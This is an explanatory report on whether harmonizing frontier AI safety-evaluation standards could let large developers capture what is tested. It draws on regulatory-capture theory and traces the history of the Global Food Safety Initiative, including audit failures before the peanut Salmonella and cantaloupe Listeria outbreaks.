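# Can harmonizing AI evaluation standards give frontier developers control of what is tested?

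## What harmonizing evaluation standards means and how it could be captured

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, to help determine whether it could cause harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), run these tests before release, as do government institutes and some independent laboratories. Because their methods differ, governments, researchers and the companies themselves have called for harmonization, which means aligning the separate standards or replacing them with one, so that everybody accepts the same result. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their own standards authority. Whoever writes a common standard has a large say in what evaluators test, how strictly they test it, and who may do the testing. Frontier developers are the firms best equipped to write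 that standard, and their own models would be tested under it.

### Tests, and standards for testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association set up by several large developers, sorts tests by method in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, usually automatically, so that results can be compared across models. In red-teaming, people attack the model to find its flaws, often posing as a particular kind of attacker. A controlled trial compares people who use the model with people who have only web search. The difference in how well the two groups complete a task, such as the steps of a dangerous laboratory protocol, is the model's "uplift". The taxonomy also separates tests of a model before guardrails are added, which look for the most it can do, from tests of the guarded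 version. The same model can correctly be rated alarming in the first kind of test and harmless in the second.

A testing standard is a document that sets out how tests should be run and reported. World Trade Organization rules describe a standard as a text from a recognised body that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, and that nobody has to follow. For a test of hacking skill, which is a set of hacking tasks, a standard might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and what the tester must report. The American standards agency NIST has drafted a standard for automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's 2026 call for comments on the draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Such standards stay voluntary until a law, a large customer or an insurer requires them.

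### Three forms of harmonization

The simplest form of harmonization is a single standard that replaces the others. The European Commission uses "harmonisation" in this narrow sense and lists it alongside mutual recognition, which removes the cost of certifying the same thing twice. Under mutual recognition, Britain and the United States could each keep their own test of a model's hacking ability and accept the other's result.

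A meta-standard is a standard that other standards must meet to be recognized. For example, the food-safety initiative GFSI compares private certification programmes with its own list of requirements. Its slogan for the result is "once certified, recognised everywhere". The owner of a meta-standard can decide whose inspections count without inspecting any factories or testing any models itself. *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance* (Fransen, 2015) found that nongovernmental organisations run most such bodies in the sustainability field, and that some of these bodies compete.

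Developers could influence each of the three forms of harmonization at a different point. With a single standard, they could influence the one process that drafts it. Mutual recognition leaves several standards in place, but a developer can have its model evaluated under the easiest one. With a meta-standard, developers could try to shape the list of requirements for recognition.

### The case for merging

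The simplest benefit of harmonizing standards is that results become comparable. If two developers test their models for dangerous biology knowledge with different methods and report different scores, a regulator cannot tell whether the models differ or only the tests do.

Merging standards also saves work. In chemical safety, governments in the Mutual Acceptance of Data arrangement accept one another's test results. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* estimates that this and harmonized tools save more than €309 million a year, and calls it a rare case in which anyone has added up the costs and benefits. It also cites a much larger figure for finance, where diverging rules supposedly cost institutions 5 to 10 percent of turnover, with smaller firms hit hardest. That figure deserves less trust because it comes from business and accountancy bodies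 and rests on perception. Still, fragmentation hurts small firms too, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a mid-2026 opinion post on the OECD's AI site, argues that standardized evaluations could make it easier for new developers to enter the market.

Developers also face pressure from their laxest competitor. A developer that spends six weeks on testing loses six weeks to a rival that skips it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a related problem in banking, where banks choose their markets or legal form so as to fall under the least rigorous regulator. A common floor, meaning a minimum that every developer must meet and may exceed, would remove some of the reward for skipping tests and for seeking out the least rigorous regulator.

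The OECD also notes drawbacks: common rules are rigid, and they differ from what each country would have chosen alone. It adds that countries co-operate more easily when they are unequal in size and one is clearly the rule-maker and the other the rule-taker. The worry about AI standards is that the same holds for companies.

### How capture would happen

Capture means that a regulated industry, or its dominant firms, consistently turns a rule-making process away from the public interest and towards its own. The fear in AI evaluation is that large developers would supply the drafts and the people for a merged standard, because they have the expertise, the models and the money. The standard would then come to fit what they already do, and rivals and regulators would inherit it. Capture by this route requires every one of these steps.

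Capture can begin only if nobody else has knowledge comparable to the developers'. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is the case, because policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. That argument was stronger a few years ago. *A five-step roadmap* counts eleven jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar testing bodies. Governments therefore have some expertise of their own, but the models remain private. The American institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers, who can withdraw.

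Expertise leads to drafts and seats only if the committee's rules favour those who participate most. European standards for AI come from a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its members come largely from industry, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, because they lack resources or do not know they can. Industry here includes many firms besides the frontier developers, so this is evidence of corporate influence in general. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy is a closer example, because large developers wrote a useful draft vocabulary for a field that lacked one.

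The large developers also have to want the same standard. Their safety frameworks, the policies in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them, differ, and a common standard would have to resolve those differences. The developers might agree on the least that any of them does, or they might adopt one firm's practice. They might also block each other and leave someone else to write the standard.

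The finished standard must also be hard to refuse, because a voluntary text that no law or contract mentions binds nobody. In Europe the pressure to adopt standards is considerable, because the AI Act relies on them to turn its general duties into concrete ones. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" only if the standards process fails.

Does merging make any of this likelier? Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a small model that helps. Each item in a benchmark carries a weight in the final score. A firm can lobby, and the weight of an item then becomes

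new weight = old weight + λ × (lobbying effort) × (how far the item favours the firm)

where λ stands for how open the design process is to influence. The firm sets the reward for a better score against the cost of lobbying. Its incentive to lobby therefore grows with the stakes attached to the score and with λ. Weights can also be all or nothing, in which case the firm is lobbying over which items go in at all, and the two economists think this is the commoner form in practice. Harmonization raises the stakes, since one good result would open every market. It may lower λ, because a single prominent committee attracts more scrutiny than five obscure ones. The model cannot say which effect is larger. Its conclusions follow from its assumptions, and the paper's own data concern something else, the pay of expert evaluators on one company's hiring platform.

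### Six control points

A control point is a decision that a firm can use to steer a standard. There are six, and the examples in the table are invented.

| Control point | The decision | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which capabilities and systems the standard covers | The standard covers biology questions in a chat window and omits agents that order laboratory supplies. One drafter is about to launch such an agent. |
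| Threshold | Which result counts as dangerous | A model fails if it completes more than 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The company that proposed 60 has a model at 55. |
| Method | How testers run and score the test | Testers may type prompts but may not retrain the model, so a capable model that has learned to refuse looks incapable. |
| Access to the test | Who sees the tasks beforehand | Committee members keep copies of the questions. An outside developer meets them on the day of the test. |
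| Recognition of testers | Whose results are valid | A laboratory qualifies only if it has already tested three frontier models, which only the large developers' usual contractors have done. |
| Revision | Who changes the standard, and when | Any change needs three quarters of the founding members, and a test that every model now passes stays in force for four years. |

Real documents already contain choices of this kind, most of them innocent. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, issued guidance on running evaluations that leaves out red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, for which it refers readers elsewhere. A law that required only this guidance would turn that choice of scope into a gap in oversight. Access can work against developers as well as for them. For example, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data the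 developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight institution that would accredit auditors of AI companies, revoke their credentials and fine them, and whoever appointed its board would influence which testers are recognized. The same paper observes that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A firm that likes the current text could therefore keep it in place for years without acting.

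A firm can use each control point to make a standard laxer, or to make it so demanding that only large companies can comply.

### Raising rivals' costs

The demanding version has a well-known theory behind it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways for a dominant firm to harm its competitors. It can sell below cost, but it then loses money immediately, and the largest seller loses the most. Or it can raise competitors' costs, which requires no sacrifice, is profitable even if the competitors stay in business, and may cost very little. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

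The strategy pays when the market price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. In their model this happens if

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

Here ΔMC is the rise in rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how sharply rivals expand. If the firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is 2.25, so the standard has to add more than $2.25 to rivals' marginal cost for every dollar it adds to the firm's own average cost.

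However, testing a model is mostly a fixed cost, about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory deals with variable costs. Fixed costs do harm in a different way, by driving some small firms out of the market and keeping others from starting, an effect Salop and Scheffman also mention.

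Suppose a common standard requires each developer to run tests that cost $20 million a year. For a large developer with revenue of $20 billion and a profit margin of 15 percent, the tests cost 0.1 percent of revenue and reduce profit from $3 billion to $2.98 billion. For a small developer with revenue of $100 million and the same margin, they cost 20 percent of revenue and turn a $15 million profit into a $5 million loss. If the small developer closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large developer gains about $15 million a year in profit, which is less than it spends on the tests. Two such rivals would have to close for it to gain overall. But if the large developer was already running these tests, the standard adds nothing to its costs, and it would gain even if only one rival closed.

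The effect on a small developer also depends on what it would have paid without the common standard. If three governments had each demanded a separate $20 million test before the merger, the developer's bill would have been $60 million, and the common standard would have cut it by two thirds. There is also some doubt about how often technology companies try to use regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that they have seldom lobbied for it for that purpose in recent decades.

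### Telling capture from expert influence

A rule that weighs more on small firms is therefore weak evidence of anything. Any fixed safety requirement does so, including a good one. Carpenter and Moss object to exactly this inference in an earlier literature, where economists found that American workplace and environmental rules burdened small firms more and concluded that large firms were using regulation as a weapon. In their own definition, capture occurs "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and a claim of capture should show three things:

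- a model of the public interest, stated definitely enough that somebody could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A hypothetical case shows how the test for capture works. A large developer offers its own biology evaluation to a standards committee, which adopts it. This alone is expert influence, and the developer may simply have had the best evaluation available. But suppose a panel of biosecurity specialists with no stake in the outcome had advised that any such evaluation must cover troubleshooting of failed experiments, and the adopted version leaves this out. The panel's advice provides a baseline, and the omission is a shift away from it. If the minutes record that the developer pressed for the omission and threatened to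 withdraw, the claim of capture is strong. If the committee instead dropped troubleshooting because two laboratories could not score it reliably, the developer got what it wanted without capturing the standard.

The baseline is hard to establish for private standards because there is often no statute setting out the rule's purpose. It can instead come from an earlier draft, the strictest of the schemes that the merger replaced, or independent advice from before the bargaining began. Intent is also hard to document. Carpenter and Moss concede that their threshold for proving capture may exclude real cases, though they believe false alarms are more common. As an example, they cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new federal railway commission alone, since it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever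 since as proof of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected.

Capture also varies in degree and direction. It is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the rule or start again. Firms may seek rules that keep competitors out, or they may weaken rules that bind themselves, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture".

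For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. They approached nobody who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. Most interviewees worried about corrosive capture of American AI policy, in which industry gets weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think American policy had already been captured.

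The interviewees named agenda-setting most often as a channel, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting included promoting the companies' own practices as the default and choosing the metrics by which others judge safety, which is close to setting the scope and method of an evaluation standard. A former congressional staffer described the motive most relevant to harmonization, which is that a large company may want its existing practice written into regulation so that it spends little more while competitors have to reach its level. Some interviewees also thought that companies could capture standards bodies and outside evaluators, and one suggested that some firms might be deliberately slowing the work of standards committees. This is testimony from a small, non-random sample about a time when none of the three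 jurisdictions the interviewees knew was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

A later and broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include framing the public debate and breaking or stretching existing law, so many of the instances would count as industry action under Carpenter and Moss's test but would not show that any rule had changed. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

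## How supermarket chains built the food-safety benchmark

The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) recognizes private certification schemes that meet its list of requirements, but owns none. Many large supermarkets and food manufacturers buy only from suppliers certified by a recognized scheme, so whoever controls the list influences how food companies around the world run their plants. Supermarket chains founded GFSI in 2000 and at first held every seat on its board. Large companies have run this benchmark for more than 25 years, long enough to see who gained control of it and how.

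### Many audits of the same factory

In the 1990s, chains such as Tesco and Sainsbury's in Britain and Albert Heijn in the Netherlands began writing detailed rules for their suppliers. Henson's *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, a background paper for the World Bank, traces the practice to a change in British law in 1990. A shop accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by proving "due diligence", meaning that it had taken care over food that somebody else had made. The chains first sent their own inspectors, but this was expensive, so they began to share standards and leave the inspections to independent auditors. The British Retail Consortium's 1998 standard was one of the first shared standards.

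A factory that supplied several chains could then face several audits that checked mostly the same things. Yves Rey, the head of quality at the French food company Danone, later said the standards overlapped by more than 95 percent. Meanwhile, mad cow disease (BSE) and other incidents had damaged public trust in food.

In May 2000 a group of retailers set up a task force within CIES, an association of food retailers and their suppliers, to deal with both problems. *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative* (Havinga and Verbruggen, 2023) lists thirteen founding chains, all based in Europe, including Tesco, Carrefour, Ahold and Walmart's British subsidiary Asda. Within three years the task force had 52 members, 37 of them European.

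The founders wanted one global standard, or a few, that they could ask every supplier to meet. Catherine François, who oversaw GFSI's management, explained in Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety through a Global Lens* (2010) that they did not write one because, after long debate in the early years, they concluded that legal, political and cultural differences would be extremely hard to overcome. She added that drafting would have taken longer than companies already using existing standards would accept. It probably helped that benchmarking let every retailer keep its own scheme. Of the first four schemes that GFSI recognized, one belonged to British retailers and another to German ones.

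The drawback of this choice, François conceded, is that recognized schemes are not fully equivalent. They share a common foundation, but some are more prescriptive than others.

### From application to recognition

Each scheme has an owner, which writes the standard that factories must meet. Certifiers send auditors to the factories and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. GFSI checks only the scheme owner. It published its first list of requirements, then called the Guidance Document, in 2001. The current edition dates from 2024, and the process handbook that GFSI (2024) issued with it sets out eight steps:

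1. The scheme owner applies, with letters of support from at least three food businesses that use the scheme or intend to.
2. The owner fills in a self-assessment, requirement by requirement, with evidence. An assessor appointed by GFSI rates the scheme on each one as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.
3. The assessor spends between one and a half and three days at the owner's office, sampling audit records and looking at how the owner supervises its certifiers.
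4. The owner has 15 working days to propose corrections and explain what caused each problem.
5. GFSI publishes the assessment for four weeks of public comment, after the owner has approved the text.
6. The owner answers the comments and completes the corrections.
7. GFSI's steering committee, which replaced the board in 2021, decides by majority vote.
8. GFSI checks every year that the scheme still complies.

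The process should take at most twelve months. When a new edition comes out, the owners of recognized schemes have nine months to reapply, though the committee can extend the deadline. GFSI suspended the handbook in November 2025 after criticism from its users, according to GFSI's *Technical Advisory Note* (2025). The current application form still has the same eight steps.

Changes to the list reach factories through the schemes. BRCGS, which owns the standard that British retailers started, applied for recognition of four standards under the 2024 edition and had to amend its rules for all four. From 10 August 2026, its auditors apply the amended rules at every site they visit, even if the site's managers have never dealt with GFSI.

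### Purchasing contracts gave the list its force

Large customers can require food businesses to get certified, though GFSI itself cannot. Henson finds that commercial contracts with major buyers are the main reason food businesses comply with private standards. Buyers may also require their suppliers to buy only from certified firms, which extends the requirement along the supply chain. Where a few buyers dominate a market, a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice.

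Walmart was the most important of these buyers in GFSI's history. In June 2007, François reports, Walmart and seven other retailers agreed to accept certificates from any of four recognized schemes. ANSI (2007), the American standards institute, counted seven retailers in all when it announced the agreement that August. The agreement spared suppliers from collecting a separate certificate for each customer. It did not yet make certification a condition of selling to Walmart, though Havinga and Verbruggen date Walmart's mandate to that year.

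Walmart announced the requirement on 4 February 2008 in *Wal-Mart Becomes First Nationwide U.S. Grocer To Adopt Global Food Safety Initiative* (2008). Suppliers of its own-brand products, and of other foods such as produce, meat and fish, had to obtain a first certification between July and December 2008 and full certification by July 2009. The Associated Press' *Wal-Mart embraces food safety standards* (2008) reported that the requirement affected thousands of own-brand factories around the world. The executive quoted in Walmart's announcement, chief compliance officer J.P. Suarez, sat on GFSI's board and urged other American retailers to adopt the same requirement.

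Havinga and Verbruggen regard the mandate as GFSI's breakthrough in the American food industry. By 2021, the 12 recognized schemes had issued more than 150,000 certificates in 162 countries. In Canada, the Government of Alberta's *Global Food Safety Initiative* says that many food processors adopt these standards "at the request, and sometimes demand" of the companies they want to supply.

Buyers also saved money. Rey said in 2010 that Danone was saving about €1 million a year because it no longer had to audit suppliers that already held a recognized certificate.

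Henson calls this private regulation of suppliers by their customers, as opposed to self-regulation. Tesco and Carrefour were setting rules for other companies, and had good reason to want those companies to be careful, because contaminated food would have been sold in their stores and often under their name. The distinction matters for AI because frontier developers who wrote a common evaluation standard would be setting the test for their own models.

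### Who votes

The comparison with AI has become closer since 2008 because GFSI began giving votes to companies whose own factories need certificates. Rey said GFSI brought him in as its first manufacturer in 2006, and a new governance structure in October 2008 gave manufacturers and food-service companies seats on the board. The table combines Havinga and Verbruggen's figures with a count of the members GFSI listed on its website in 2025 and 2026, and it counts the fruit company Dole as a manufacturer.

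| Year | Body | Retail and food service | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Board | 8 retailers | none |
| 2020 | Board | 11 retailers, 2 food-service firms | 10 |
| 2021 | Steering committee | 9 in all | 13 |
| 2025 | Steering committee | 4 retailers, 2 food-service firms | 8 |
| 2026 | Steering committee | 6 retailers, 3 food-service firms | 9 |

Manufacturers had a majority of the seats in 2021 and now hold exactly half. They include Nestlé, Danone, Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Mars. All of Danone's plants had recognized certificates by 2010, and Rey said that Nestlé and Coca-Cola were following the same policy. These companies therefore set rules for the suppliers they buy from and must also meet those rules as producers.

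No European supermarket chain sits on the committee in 2026, and its only link to the thirteen founders is Walmart, which came in through Asda. Control of the benchmark stayed with large food corporations as a class, but not with the particular companies that founded it.

Under GFSI's public governance rules (2022), only retailers and manufacturers that belong to its parent association, the Consumer Goods Forum (the successor to CIES), can apply for a seat on the committee. The candidate's chief executive must nominate them, and the sitting members vote on admission. Each company has one vote. If the committee can't reach consensus, a proposal needs the support of more than two thirds of those present, including "a reasonable balance of manufacturers and retailers" as judged by the two co-chairs. This resembles a balance rule, which limits the weight of any one interest group, but it protects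 only these two groups of companies from each other. Above the committee, the Forum's board of more than 50 chief executives approves GFSI's objectives and strategy, and the Forum appoints GFSI's staff.

Everyone else can advise but has no formal vote. Havinga and Verbruggen list farmers, small and medium-sized firms, auditors, certifiers, scheme owners, accreditation bodies, consultants, consumers, governments and international organisations in this category. Some of them take part in working groups that draft requirements. Until 2019, the rules for the technical working groups set aside four places each for manufacturers, retailers and service providers, four for certifiers and accreditation bodies combined, and a place for every recognized scheme owner. The 2021 rules dropped these numbers and let the steering committee decide the composition, which it should balance "where possible".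 Certifiers and scheme owners may apply to join the group that works on the benchmark, but member companies have priority, according to GFSI's *Application Form*.

GFSI excludes scheme owners and certifiers from the committee to keep it impartial. This is a sound reason, because a scheme owner with a vote could help decide on its own recognition or keep out a competitor. But it does not apply to farmers or consumers, who have no scheme to sell. François explained in 2010 that GFSI began as a response to retailers' needs, that its members already knew enough about what consumers needed, and that the work was highly technical. She expected consumer associations to become "essential" and to have a better place in the governance structure, but in 2022 the rules still gave them no vote.

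### Retailers left their own shops out

Of the six control points, scope most clearly reflects the founders' interests. GFSI's rules exclude product quality, animal welfare, social issues and the environment. A committee with votes for unions or environmental groups might well have chosen a broader scope, like that of the forest and seafood standards. The narrow scope can also be defended on practical grounds, because companies with very different views on animal welfare can agree that food should not contain salmonella.

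The omission of shops is harder to defend on those grounds, because food can become unsafe on a delicatessen counter as well as in a factory. Havinga and Verbruggen found that none of the recognized schemes covered food retailing, although retailers had founded GFSI and were still powerful in it. They conclude that GFSI was meant to regulate the supply chains of large retailers and manufacturers, and that there was "apparently" no need to regulate retail itself.

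GFSI's 2026 list now includes one small exception, the Freshcare Supply Chain standard, which covers retail and wholesale. No standard on the list covers catering, although Starbucks, Restaurant Brands International and Yum! Brands have seats on the steering committee. But the GFSI (2025) application form lists both retail and catering as categories, so a scheme owner could seek recognition for either.

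This makes lack of demand a better explanation than deliberate exclusion. A supermarket can refuse to buy from a dairy until it gets certified, but the dairy has little power to demand the same of the supermarket. No customer with comparable power demands it either, so few scheme owners have reason to offer certification for shops. Walmart says in *Access to safer healthier food and products* that its stores that prepare fresh food are regularly audited by independent auditors. These audits use Walmart's own standards, while its suppliers must meet a common one. The trade magazine New Food describes a recent international standard for retail and wholesale, ISO 22002-7, as closing "a key gap in the food value chain".

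By Carpenter and Moss's test, the retail exemption is evidence that the benchmark fits its founders' interests. It doesn't prove capture, because nobody has documented that retailers acted to keep shops out. For AI standards, how such an exemption arises may matter more than the motive, because companies that set rules through their purchasing power will leave themselves out of those rules even if nobody intends it.

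### The other five control points

To be recognized, a scheme must meet every requirement, and its owner must close every finding before the committee votes. The committee also decides what the requirements are, and therefore how demanding recognition is. Havinga and Verbruggen observe that GFSI raises its requirements step by step, since excessive costs could drive suppliers and certifiers out of the system.

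GFSI's assessor reads documents and samples records at the scheme owner's office but does not visit factories. Certifiers audit the factories, and under the 2024 requirements the audited company owns the resulting report and decides who may read it (GFSI 2024, summary of changes). A supermarket can insist on seeing the report before it signs a contract, but shoppers and researchers have no comparable way to demand it.

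Large companies gain little advantage here from access to the test, because the requirements are public and a scheme owner can study all of them before applying. The barriers to applying are low. The entry fee is €1,800, although the owner must also pay for the assessment. The three letters of support can come from producers as well as supermarkets, and in 2024 GFSI stopped requiring a scheme to have operated for a year and to have ten valid certificates in each category.

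GFSI has made heavier use of its power over the recognition of testers. Certifiers need accreditation from a member of an international network of accreditation bodies, and no certifier may own a recognized scheme. EFSIS, one of the first four recognized schemes, lost its place under the second condition because the company behind it carried out its own audits. It gave up its new application because it could not meet the requirements. The industry body enforced this separation of roles against one of its earliest participants, which is hard to explain as a favour to insiders.

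The 2024 edition caused a dispute by asking individual auditors to hold a relevant degree, or to have completed a higher education course "or equivalent". Auditors had no vote on the rule, but GFSI responded to the objections by clarifying that it did not mean to exclude people who had learned through professional training and experience. Tony-C (2025) quoted the clarification in *GFSI Unlocks Benchmarking for BMRs v2024 with New Governance Framework*, a thread on a practitioners' forum. One forum member with 25 years in the industry replied that the list of accepted subjects had been too narrow and that GFSI had lost goodwill.

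Member companies control the benchmark most directly through its revision. People from Nestlé and the Canadian retailer Loblaw led the working group that wrote the 2024 edition, according to GFSI, and the steering committee oversaw the process. Scheme owners then have to change their standards or lose recognition, but their co-operation is still necessary. They were due to start applying for recognition under the new edition in January 2025, but the process stalled, and GFSI opened applications only that November, after what it called "key governance reforms". It also gave existing scheme owners six more months, until May 2026. GFSI's *Latest News & Resources* records the recognition of a Japanese standard under the new edition in August 2026, twenty months after its publication.

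### Government schemes before an industry body

In 2014 GFSI opened a separate route for certification schemes that governments own. If the contents of a submitted scheme match GFSI's requirements, GFSI declares it "technically equivalent". Unlike with full recognition, GFSI does not assess how the owner governs and operates the scheme. Havinga and Verbruggen think the likely purpose was to accept Chinese schemes, which state agencies run. A Chinese scheme obtained the status, and so did schemes of the Canadian Grain Commission and the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA expanded one of its farm audits to qualify.

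These were voluntary certification schemes, and no government submitted its food law for approval. But public agencies accepted an assessment by GFSI, in which they have no vote, because farmers and processors with a public certificate wanted access to private buyers. Havinga and Verbruggen see this as a sign of the authority GFSI had acquired. They add that working with governments gives it more legitimacy, because people widely expect governments to serve the public interest.

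The arrangement also damaged GFSI's standing with some of its own users. Henson reports serious doubts about the equivalence of certain government schemes, especially the Chinese one, and of cases where the same organisation sets the standard and certifies against it. The rule that kept EFSIS out applied less strictly to states. In 2024 GFSI stopped barring government-owned schemes from full recognition, so a public agency can now apply on the same terms as a private owner and have its governance assessed too.

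### GFSI's case for itself

GFSI presents itself as an open organisation that large companies happen to lead. It publishes its rules, its requirements and summaries of its main committee meetings, and it has a complaints procedure and term limits for committee members. Its main evidence of openness is public consultation. It received 2,672 comments on the 2024 edition and says it considered every one, including those that arrived late (GFSI, 2024). The working group marked each comment as agreed, misunderstood, an opportunity for improvement, or lacking consensus, and GFSI published the comments with names removed.

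The 68 respondents submitted an average of about 39 comments each. Consultation on this scale probably reaches mainly organisations with specialist staff. Because the names were removed, outsiders cannot check whose comments changed the text. The working group could also reject any comment. Still, an opponent of a requirement could put a detailed objection on record and see how the group had classified it.

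GFSI responded to the charge that private standards shut out poorer producers by launching its Global Markets Programme, for manufacturers in 2011 and for farms and other primary producers in 2012. Companies with underdeveloped food-safety systems use the programme to work towards recognized certification in stages. According to Havinga and Verbruggen, GFSI created it because international organisations had criticised private standards as trade barriers and because GFSI's members wanted more certified suppliers in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

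Since 2016 GFSI has also held annual meetings with government officials. The committee that organises them has eleven members from national bodies, six from international ones and one from GFSI. Governments have used the meetings to question whether audits are reliable and whether GFSI's requirements fit national law. GFSI expects the committee's members to commit to "building trust in GFSI".

Havinga and Verbruggen explain these changes through legitimacy, meaning acceptance and credibility among the people an organisation seeks to govern. Companies may accept a private rule-maker because it serves their interests, because they think its aims and procedures are right, or because they can no longer imagine doing without it. Acceptance out of self-interest is the least stable. GFSI began with this kind of acceptance, as retailers wanted fewer audits and lower costs. It later added formal procedures,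 outside experts and partnerships with governments, many of them after public criticism. But the original distribution of power changed much less than the procedures, and in Havinga and Verbruggen's judgment, economic self-interest prompted some reforms and "delayed or prevented others". They worked mainly from public documents and a small number of interviews, so their account is better evidence of what GFSI changed than of what its members said in private.

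Henson reports that even some large chains now doubt that all recognized schemes are equivalent, and again insist on a particular scheme or add their own requirements. Their suppliers may then need a second recognized certificate, which is the duplication GFSI set out to end.

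## Whether the food-safety benchmark became weaker or stricter

GFSI's written requirements became stricter over its first two decades, but auditors did not check compliance reliably. A standard's strictness depends on those checks as well as on its text. The stricter text is evidence against the idea that large food companies used their control of GFSI to weaken the standard. GFSI's slowness in tightening the audits is better evidence of self-interest.

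### What each edition added

The earliest editions of GFSI's list mostly set out what an application had to contain, the steps of the procedure and some deadlines. According to *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative*, every later edition tightened the requirements. By 2020 the list had general requirements for all schemes and specific ones for twenty kinds of business, from farms to packaging makers.

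GFSI usually added requirements after bad publicity about a weakness. It set up a working group, and the group's advice often became a requirement. GFSI added food fraud to the list after the 2013 horsemeat scandal, when horsemeat was found in European products sold as beef. Later additions covered auditor training, the frequency and scope of audits, and "food safety culture", meaning how seriously managers and workers take safety day to day. The 2020 edition also required scheme owners to review their certifiers' performance every year.

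The benchmark became stricter partly because the companies demanding more safety pay only part of the cost. Henson notes that third-party standards shift the cost of proving compliance from buyers to sellers. Buyers choose the level of safety that limits their own commercial losses from unsafe food, which Henson says could even produce too much food safety. Frontier developers would have the opposite incentive because they would have to pass their own test.

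Unannounced audits took much longer to add. They are an obvious improvement, because a plant that knows the date can clean up and put its best staff on shift. Yet GFSI's participants discussed them for years before the list included them, first as an option and later as a requirement in some form. Havinga and Verbruggen attribute the delay to conflicting interests and resistance but don't identify who resisted, so the delay is weak evidence of capture by member companies in particular.

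Hardly any plants chose unannounced audits when they were optional. *Essays on Food Safety Economics* (Wang, 2023) studied American meat and poultry plants certified under BRC, which British retailers started, or SQF, another recognized scheme. BRC added a plus sign to grades from unannounced audits so that buyers could see the difference, but fewer than 1.5 percent of plants signed up. Among the SQF plants, 284 of 2,087 scheduled recertification audits (about 14 percent) between 2014 and 2017 were unannounced.

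The dispute over auditor exams is better documented. Some scheme owners preferred their own training and tests, and certifiers feared that auditors would have to pass several exams at extra cost and for no benefit. Since 2019 auditors have had to pass a GFSI knowledge exam. The scheme owners run it and must accept one another's results, so each auditor takes it once. In this case the resistance came from the testing industry, and GFSI got its exam by addressing the objection about cost.

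### Top ratings before two outbreaks

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut products for other food companies at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. On 27 March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a baking institute that inspects food plants, rated the plant "superior". Salmonella in the company's products then sickened 691 people in 46 states and Canada, and nine of them died. A recall that began in January 2009 covered more than 3,900 products from over 350 companies.

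*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audit missed the danger. The company knew in advance when the auditors were coming. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry Salmonella. Federal investigators later found company test records showing Salmonella in its products as far back as June 2007.

Others besides AIB missed the problem. Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) reported that state inspectors had found only minor faults and that, according to AIB's president, another auditor had also praised the plant in 2008. But CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reported that Nestlé had audited the peanut company's facilities in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it. The dates differ, so this is not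 a clean comparison of auditors, but Nestlé's inspectors worked for the company that a bad ingredient would have harmed, while the peanut company paid for the AIB audits.

The second case is Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado. In 2011 an outbreak of Listeria from its melons caused 146 known infections and 30 deaths. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarizes the findings of a US House committee. Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the auditing company Primus Labs, gave the farm 95 percent and a "superior" rating in August 2010, and 96 percent in July 2011, a few weeks before the outbreak.

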